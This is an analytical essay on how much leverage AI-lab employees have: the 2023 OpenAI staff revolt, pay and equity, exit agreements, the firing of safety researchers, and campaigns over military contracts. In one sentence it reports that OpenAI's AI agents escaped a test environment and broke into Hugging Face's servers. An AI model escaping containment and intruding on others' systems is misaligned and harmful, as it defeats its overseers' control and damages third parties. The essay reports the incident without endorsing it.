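| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 150 | 500 | 650 |
| 50 | 650 | 700 |
| 45 | 700 | 745 |
| 25 | Never sign | 745 |

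If only 80 people had been willing to sign unprompted, the count would have stopped at 80. Microsoft's offer could therefore have had a large effect by persuading a few more people to go first. It probably also lowered everyone else's threshold for signing, because anyone who lost their job could take one at Microsoft.

Early support from senior people helped the letter gain signatures. Murati, who had been the board's choice as chief executive until the day before, signed first. Over the weekend, hundreds of employees had already shown their support online, many by posting a heart or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Posting a heart carried little risk and showed colleagues roughly how many others agreed. Staff then signed the letter in Google Docs, which Brockman recalled temporarily crashed under the rush, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president talks about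 the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

The counts fit the model but don't prove it. The letter circulated overnight, so some people may have signed late only because they were asleep. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing when each person first saw the letter and how many names were on it when they signed.

### Loyalty, anger and fear

The three researchers who resigned on the Friday did so before Microsoft had offered them anything. They had valuable shares at stake and no guaranteed job. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Carter (2023) reported in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk to get Sam Altman back* that several signatories held work visas they could lose along with their jobs.

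Employees' loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from their financial interest, because many presumably thought he was the reason their shares were worth so much. The early resignations are still good evidence that a group of senior staff would have left even without an offer from Microsoft, but they are much weaker evidence of what the several hundred other employees would have done.

The board made it easy to side with Altman by explaining so little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's executives, including Murati, gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Microsoft couldn't get an explanation either. In an email reproduced in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott told colleagues on the Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Nadella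 suspected jealousy. Scott and Nadella both treated the dismissal as the result of a personal quarrel, which gave Microsoft little reason to respect it.

Murati could have told the staff more. Toner testified that Murati's complaints about Altman had been a significant factor in the board's decision, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said in her deposition that her concerns had been entirely about management, so she may never have thought they justified firing him. Toner also had an interest in sharing the blame. But the threshold model suggests Toner was right about Murati's importance. If Murati, the best-known executive left at the company, had defended the dismissal with evidence, the letter would have lacked its first signature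 and doubtful colleagues would have had a reason to wait.

Toner's claim that employees feared retaliation is harder to check. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", but this is second-hand and describes persuasion more than threats. Fortune (2024) described a non-disparagement clause under which former employees who criticised OpenAI could lose their equity. The clause helps to explain why people who left stayed quiet, but it is only indirect evidence about why employees signed the staff letter in November 2023.

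Fear is a more plausible motive for the last employees who signed than for the first. Early on Monday the board was still in charge and had just appointed a new chief executive, so signing was the riskier choice. By evening Altman looked likely to return, and the roughly 25 people who had not signed would have been easy to identify. The rise from 700 to 745 signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees wanted Altman back.

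Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, gave a different reason for signing. She testified that she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. A report carried by SarkariForms quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". Toner's reasoning was very similar. Many employees saw Microsoft's offer as a safety net, but Campbell and the directors wanted to avoid a move to Microsoft.

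### Would the staff have left?

Not all 745 signatories would have gone to Microsoft. Campbell signed to keep the staff away from it. Employees would also have given up shares in one of the world's fastest-growing companies for a promise from a much larger, slower-growing one. Microsoft had set up a legal shell and estimated a budget, but hundreds of people can't negotiate contracts in a day. In Granovetter's terms, most people surely had a higher threshold for quitting than for signing.

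A smaller exodus could still have crippled OpenAI. Losing 200 people, including most of the senior researchers, might have done nearly as much damage as losing 700, and each departure would have made it easier for the next person to leave. The research director had already resigned, dozens of others had said they would, and the executives had threatened to follow. Competitors were also recruiting. On the Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to publicly support the team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

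The directors could not wait to see whether employees would carry out their threat to leave, because people who had moved to Microsoft would be hard to bring back. They also had few alternatives left. Amodei had refused, Shear had little support among the staff, and Sutskever had changed sides in what he later called "a Hail Mary" to save the company. The three remaining directors were probably right to take the threat seriously. Even if they thought most of the signatories were bluffing, holding out would have risked the nonprofit's control over the technology.

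### Whose interests prevailed?

The case for the staff is that they corrected a badly handled dismissal. Besides denying Altman a hearing, the directors had not looked at his or Brockman's personnel files, Toner acknowledged, and they had no workable plan for the following week. Nadella called it "amateur city". Employees saw far more of the company's daily work than a part-time board did, and almost all of them objected. Employees have good reason to doubt a board's judgement if it can't explain its most important decision to them.

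But the staff demanded much more than a fair procedure. Before anyone had tested the allegations, they called in their letter for Altman to return and the directors to resign. They could have demanded an independent investigation instead, with Altman suspended until it was finished. An investigation came later as part of the settlement, under new directors whom Altman had discussed with Microsoft.

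Those discussions are the best evidence for the opposing view, that commercial interests defeated the board meant to restrain them. On 21 November Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He admitted in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reported from the unredacted messages. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Altman asked the Microsoft executives "can you guys live with it?" when he proposed the final three names.

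Nadella pointed out that Altman's side had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor added that the old directors had formally appointed the new ones. Microsoft also didn't get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers still joined the board. Still, Microsoft had no vote, yet it helped screen the people who would oversee its business partner on behalf of a charity. When asked why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

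Microsoft benefited from the result, as Meyer (2023) said in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* on the day Altman's return took effect. It kept its partnership and its chief contact at OpenAI, and avoided a bill of $25 billion or more. Microsoft also had a lot to protect. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

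The evidence supports both the staff's complaint about procedure and the critics' view of the outcome. Many signatories did not want to serve Microsoft or Thrive, and some signed out of concern for safety. But the employees' shares, Microsoft's investment and the investors' planned purchase all depended on OpenAI continuing much as before, and Altman's return was the quickest way to ensure that. No comparable group supported the directors' oversight. Employees who shared the board's doubts about Altman were best placed to defend it, but the board had given most of them no evidence to act on.

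Altman later conceded part of the critics' argument. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he qualified this when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, noting that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. Campbell, who had signed to keep OpenAI's safety work alive, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, and she left.

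## What strengthens or weakens a researcher's threat to leave?

Researchers usually have more leverage when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, Rosie Campbell was one of 745 OpenAI employees who signed a letter threatening to quit, which helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. When she left on her own about a year later, OpenAI made no publicly known policy change. A few researchers have far more individual leverage than she did, mostly because a rival would pay a great deal for what they know.

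### Few people can run frontier training

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's estimate that "maybe 100 people in the world" know how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number has since grown. In China, a headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on pay in Chinese AI companies, estimated that about 200 people can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Both figures are guesses by people in the industry, but a shortage on roughly this scale is plausible because researchers learn this work by running tens of thousands of chips at once, and only a few companies have that many.

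Chinese researchers call their know-how a "recipe". It covers the size of the model, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) or more, so a rival can save money by hiring someone who already knows what fails. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who worked at Alibaba on pretraining models that handle images as well as text, and moved to ByteDance in 2024. His work at ByteDance helped lay the basis for Seedance, its successful video model. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a rival can learn part of the recipe without hiring anyone.

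A company that loses a researcher to a rival may also face a stronger competitor. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that buyers base their offers on how much it would hurt them if a rival got the person. On this view, the very high pay goes to whichever job is currently the bottleneck, so researchers lose the premium and much of their leverage when their speciality stops being the bottleneck, even if they are as skilled as before.

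### California lets researchers join a rival

California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. English courts will enforce reasonable restrictions, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in London on paid leave for up to a year. That delay weakens a researcher's threat to leave, because a rival will pay less for knowledge that is a year old.

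California protects trade secrets, so researchers can take their skill and general experience to a competitor, but not code or confidential results. The line is hard to draw when the valuable knowledge is a researcher's memory of which approaches failed. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The prospect of such a lawsuit might deter even researchers who would win it from leaving.

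### How former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic

Researchers can also start a rival company. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. Among them were Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led research on how models improve with more computing power and data. The group knew much of how OpenAI built its models, and it raised $124 million in its first funding round.

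The departure of Anthropic's founders did not stop OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. The founders could set policy at their new company but gave up their influence over OpenAI. OpenAI also lost some of the senior people most worried about safety, which may have made it harder for the colleagues who stayed to argue for caution.

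Anthropic strengthened the leverage of researchers who came later by giving them another frontier lab to join. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined in August. Whether they objected to OpenAI's priorities or preferred Anthropic's, both could leave without giving up frontier research.

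But moving to a rival doesn't help someone who objects to the whole industry's pace. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), he warned that the leading companies, including both of his former employers, were gambling with people's lives by racing to build more powerful models.

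Founding a frontier company now takes far more money than it did in 2021. Famous researchers can still raise it, as Sutskever did for Safe Superintelligence and Murati did for Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025. But their new companies have the same trouble keeping staff as their old employers. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to be at OpenAI, leading research on using AI to improve AI.

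### What Meta's offers did to pay

In mid-2025 Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" lab, and Altman said publicly that it had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. They disagree mostly about whether to call the money a signing bonus. One young researcher, Matt Deitke, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years.

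After OpenAI lost several researchers to Meta, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and he promised to adjust pay. That August the company gave one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individuals. He thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta had picked that person.

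OpenAI also changed its vesting rules, under which employees earn a grant of shares gradually, often over four years, and forfeit the rest if they leave early. Many companies add a "cliff", a minimum period before the first shares vest. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in 2025 and abolished it at the end of the year, and xAI made a similar change. Both companies wanted to attract recruits, but the change also meant that new employees lost less by quitting.

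Even very large payments don't keep researchers for long. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Less than two years later he joined OpenAI. 钛媒体's *全网吹爆 Noam 加盟，但 OpenAI 的亏损账单又厚了一页* presents the price of hiring him as another burden on a company already making heavy losses. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, also left Google to join Anthropic.

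Data on ordinary turnover are easy to misread. By one count that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so it had a lot of turnover but no growth. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was 0.8 years. This doesn't show that Anthropic struggles to keep researchers, because its research staff had grown by about 150% in a year. If a team of 100 grows to 250 and nobody leaves, 150 of the 250 arrived within the past year, so the median tenure must be under a year.

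### A few stars and everyone else

Most researchers never see a nine-figure offer. 智能涌现 gives a rough picture of pay at Chinese companies, where a million yuan is about $140,000:

| Group | Yearly package, in yuan | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures | Over 100 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known researchers | Over 10 million | About 10–20 at each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more | Dozens at each company |
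| Ordinary researchers | 2–3 million | The largest group |

American pay is higher but probably just as uneven. An ordinary researcher can usually find another well-paid job quickly, but the company can replace them just as quickly.

The few star researchers can bargain over more than pay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes favourable vesting schedules and loose rules on posting online that let top researchers mock rivals and give their own views of the AI race. When a large company hires a startup's top researchers and licenses its technology without buying the startup, those researchers can make a lot of money while the colleagues they leave behind hold worthless stock options.

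How researchers use their leverage depends on why they joined. According to 新智元, Amodei warned Anthropic's staff in 2026 that more and more people were coming for the money instead of the mission. Someone who came for money can credibly threaten to leave for a better offer, but is unlikely to give up that offer in exchange for a safer product launch.

### How shares tie people to a company

Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that by late 2026 Anthropic was spending more than $100,000 per employee per month. Employees' shares were worth far more. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share and closed the day at $97.17. At the listing price, the 2.8 billion shares promised to staff through options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO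 Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026).

That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. The total includes awards that staff have not yet earned and some that belong to people who have left, and it does not subtract the roughly $5 billion that option holders must pay to buy their shares. Wealth is also concentrated among those who joined early, so an office manager hired in 2021 may be freer to quit than a brilliant researcher hired last spring. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which leaves at least 2,500 with less. The same estimate puts the number of early employees with more than $100 million each at 600, while Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts it at 400 or more.

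Unvested stock options make leaving expensive. The average Anthropic option lets its holder buy a share for $2.91, so it was worth $94.26 at the closing price on the first day of trading. An employee with 100,000 unvested options would have given up about $9.4 million by resigning then. If the share price fell to $30, she would give up about $2.7 million. A rival therefore has to pay more to replace what she would lose when Anthropic's share price is higher.

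Vested shares that can be sold strengthen a researcher's threat to leave. Someone with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, so the threat is believable even without a rival's offer.

Companies gain some control over staff by deciding when they may sell their shares. In a tender offer, a private company usually chooses who can take part and how much each person can sell. OpenAI used to let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares but limited former employees to $2 million, so leaving made it harder to sell even fully vested shares. OpenAI agreed to equal limits in June 2024, after a public dispute over how it treated people who left.

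A stock-market listing takes much of this control away, though usually not at once, because most companies impose a lock-up, a period after the listing when staff and earlier investors can't sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual and letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the listing itself. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the new wealth would drive people out, and two weeks later it was still too early to tell.

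### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used equity to keep former employees quiet. Its staff held "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of the company's future profits. When employees left, OpenAI asked them to sign a release promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. The documents governing the units allowed OpenAI to cancel even vested units if the person didn't sign within 60 days. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from tender offers, which would leave them no practical way to sell their units.

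Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Because he had not promised to keep the terms secret, he could hint at them in public. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox on 17 May, three days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving.

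Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the cancellation powers and that Altman had signed. Several executives had approved these terms, and OpenAI staff had warned departing colleagues about what they could lose, though Altman may have signed without reading every clause.

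Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. They still had to protect confidential information.

The clause had mainly made it expensive to speak out after leaving. A researcher who signed and kept quiet lost nothing, so OpenAI could lose the researcher without much embarrassment. A single resignation puts pressure on a company mainly through what colleagues, journalists and regulators learn from it. The agreements removed much of that pressure, although researchers were still formally free to leave.

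### The dismissals of October 2026

A company can also end a critic's threat to leave by dismissing them first, and the critic then loses any unvested shares. Most California employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, although whistleblower law limits this.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all from its safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told reporters it had found a pattern of misconduct.

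Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the reasons that the three reported:

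- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang, a programme manager, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had granted her the access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
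- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In that letter, published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no further details.

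OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge the case. All three had written openly about AI's dangers in September. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated those posts, which gives some support to its claim that it did not fire the three for speaking out. But the company could easily tolerate general complaints and still object to staff who gave an outside investigator more than its executives wanted. Security is also a real concern at a company that holds dangerous models, and an employee can break a legitimate rule while acting honestly.

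OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only sent outside researchers a safety document for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, which is very close to Balesni's defence. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details of that firing came from Aschenbrenner himself.

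The October case makes it riskier for remaining employees to talk to auditors, whoever is right about it. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that looks similar. The three researchers wrote that current employees were already afraid to speak up.

### Why safety researchers have less leverage

Losing a safety researcher hurts a company less, at least at first, than losing someone who makes its models more capable. Suppose postponing a launch would do a company 10 units of harm. Losing the engineer who keeps its training runs stable would do 25, and losing the researcher who tests its models for deception would do 4. If each credibly threatens to quit over the launch, the company should give in to the engineer but let the researcher leave. The less a company's leaders care about safety, the less harm they will see in losing the researcher,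 so the threat is weakest at the companies where it is most needed.

The 2024 departures from OpenAI fit this pattern. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left by that August. The company kept releasing new models. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about those risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it published. Safety researchers who leave in protest may not be replaced, or may be replaced by people who object less.

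The two kinds of work overlap. Leike and Schulman both helped develop the training methods that made chatbots follow instructions, so their skills were valuable to any developer. Losing safety staff also does more harm to a company under outside scrutiny. OpenAI dismissed its METR contact just after news broke that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating its safety practices, which was a bad time to appear hostile to auditors.

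Safety researchers gain much more leverage when colleagues who build the models share their concerns. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his criticisms. Anthropic would find it much harder to replace everyone who agreed with Coxon than to replace him alone.

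## What have employee campaigns changed?

In September 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Most Google employees learned this from the press in March 2018. Thousands of them then signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

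### Google's pledge and its repeal

More than 4,000 Google employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published a set of AI principles in which the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. This fell short of what the staff had asked for, because Google kept the right to do other military work.

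Staff pressure explains most of this result. The Pentagon still wanted the work, the law hadn't changed, and Greene reportedly told employees that Google would not choose Maven again because the backlash had been so bad. Many of the objectors were machine-learning specialists whom any rival would have hired. But Google gave up little at the time. It told staff the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of its 2017 revenue, though internal emails suggested the work could eventually bring in $250 million a year.

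Project Maven continued without Google. The data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and by early 2026 its Maven software was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude models.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, until February 2025, when the company deleted the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Nobody outside Google had any right to enforce the pledge, so it depended on the staff's ability to protest again, which had weakened by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. The following month about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military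 contracts, but the letter had no visible effect.

Google employees tried again in April 2026, when more than 600 asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within days, Google reportedly signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### OpenAI's safety resignations in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that his superalignment team had struggled to get enough compute, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and the control of future models.

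Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. On 28 May the board set up a safety committee that included Altman. That September it became an independent committee without him and could delay model releases.

The resignations probably prompted the first version of the committee, because the board acted within two weeks of them. They are less clearly a cause of the September change, because several US senators had questioned OpenAI about safety in the meantime. Neither change gave safety researchers the compute that Leike had said they lacked.

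Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tried a different approach in June 2024. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. In an open letter about the "right to warn", they pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Mowshowitz described their aim as giving employees something they could do if a frontier lab endangered safety. They asked companies to accept four principles:

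- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, so long as employees protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

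The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, so they could not get colleagues to sign too, as the first signatories had in November 2023.

OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier developer adopted all four of the letter's principles. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, before the letter appeared, and it published its internal policy on raising concerns that October. Legislators took up the letter's ideas more fully than the companies did, and California law now protects some AI whistleblowers. The thirteen signatories could do little damage by leaving, and most had already left, so their influence came from persuading people outside the companies.

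### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. That July a court released emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. According to Constantin (2026), the emails confirm that the two men were arguing about these limits, not about access to the models.

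The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military contracts. The US had previously reserved that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic's refusal would achieve little if the Pentagon could buy the same service from a competitor. Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to prevent this with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the same two uses. More than 300 people from Google and 60 from OpenAI had signed by the day of the deadline, and the total approached 900 within a few days. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits.

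The employees didn't get a united front, because hours after the deadline OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits, but critics, including some of his own staff, objected that it relied too heavily on existing law. Within days OpenAI added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned over the agreement.

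OpenAI's staff therefore probably helped improve the contract but could not stop it. Customers also helped, many by deleting ChatGPT in protest that weekend. At Google, the letters had no visible effect on the agreement the company reached in April.

Anthropic's own researchers wanted the company to hold firm. Curi reports that they complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash, but does not name any of them or describe a proposal they blocked. The claim is plausible because many of them had joined Anthropic for its stated principles, and the company might have lost people it could not easily replace if it had retreated. The contract, by contrast, was worth at most about 1.4% of a year's sales at the rate Anthropic reported that February. But Amodei had publicly committed to the same limits and might well have refused without pressure from his staff. The researchers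 probably had more influence afterwards, by making it harder to win support for a compromise inside the company.

Some investors pushed the other way, urging Anthropic to calm the dispute, according to press reports in March. The reports also said that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amodei did not give up either limit. Anthropic's cloud partners also had a reason to want a settlement, since they sold Claude to customers who worked for the military. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, as did more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, who signed a brief in a personal capacity.

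Anthropic and the government clashed a second time in June, when the government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cites a source who said that Jassy was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns that week. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, goes further and traces the crackdown to a phone call from Jassy. That dispute concerned the security of the models, so Jassy's reported role in it is not evidence that Amazon pressed Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms.

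Anthropic still faces consequences for its refusal. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the company has done worse in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington. In September a senior Pentagon official said the department still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Insider Monkey's *The Pentagon Doubled Down on Its Anthropic Blacklist*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

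### A letter that the executives signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that has 1,171 signatories. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

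They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained on the day of the launch, they wanted the option to exist in case AI outran the people building it. Several of the signatories run the companies or their research:

| Company | Senior signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah |
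| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The same day, Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed it.

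The signatories used no leverage against Anthropic or OpenAI. They did not threaten to withhold anything, they addressed the government, and their employers agreed with them. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of how many people would have followed a more confrontational call. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ nearly 10,000 people, so even if every signatory worked at one of the two, they would make up only about an eighth of the staff.

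An executive can sincerely want a way to slow the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose that two companies each choose between slowing and racing, and that one of them values the four possible results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company and its rival each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2. Each would get 3 if something made them both slow down. A chief executive in this position has good reason to sign a letter asking the government to make both companies slow down, and will keep racing until it does.

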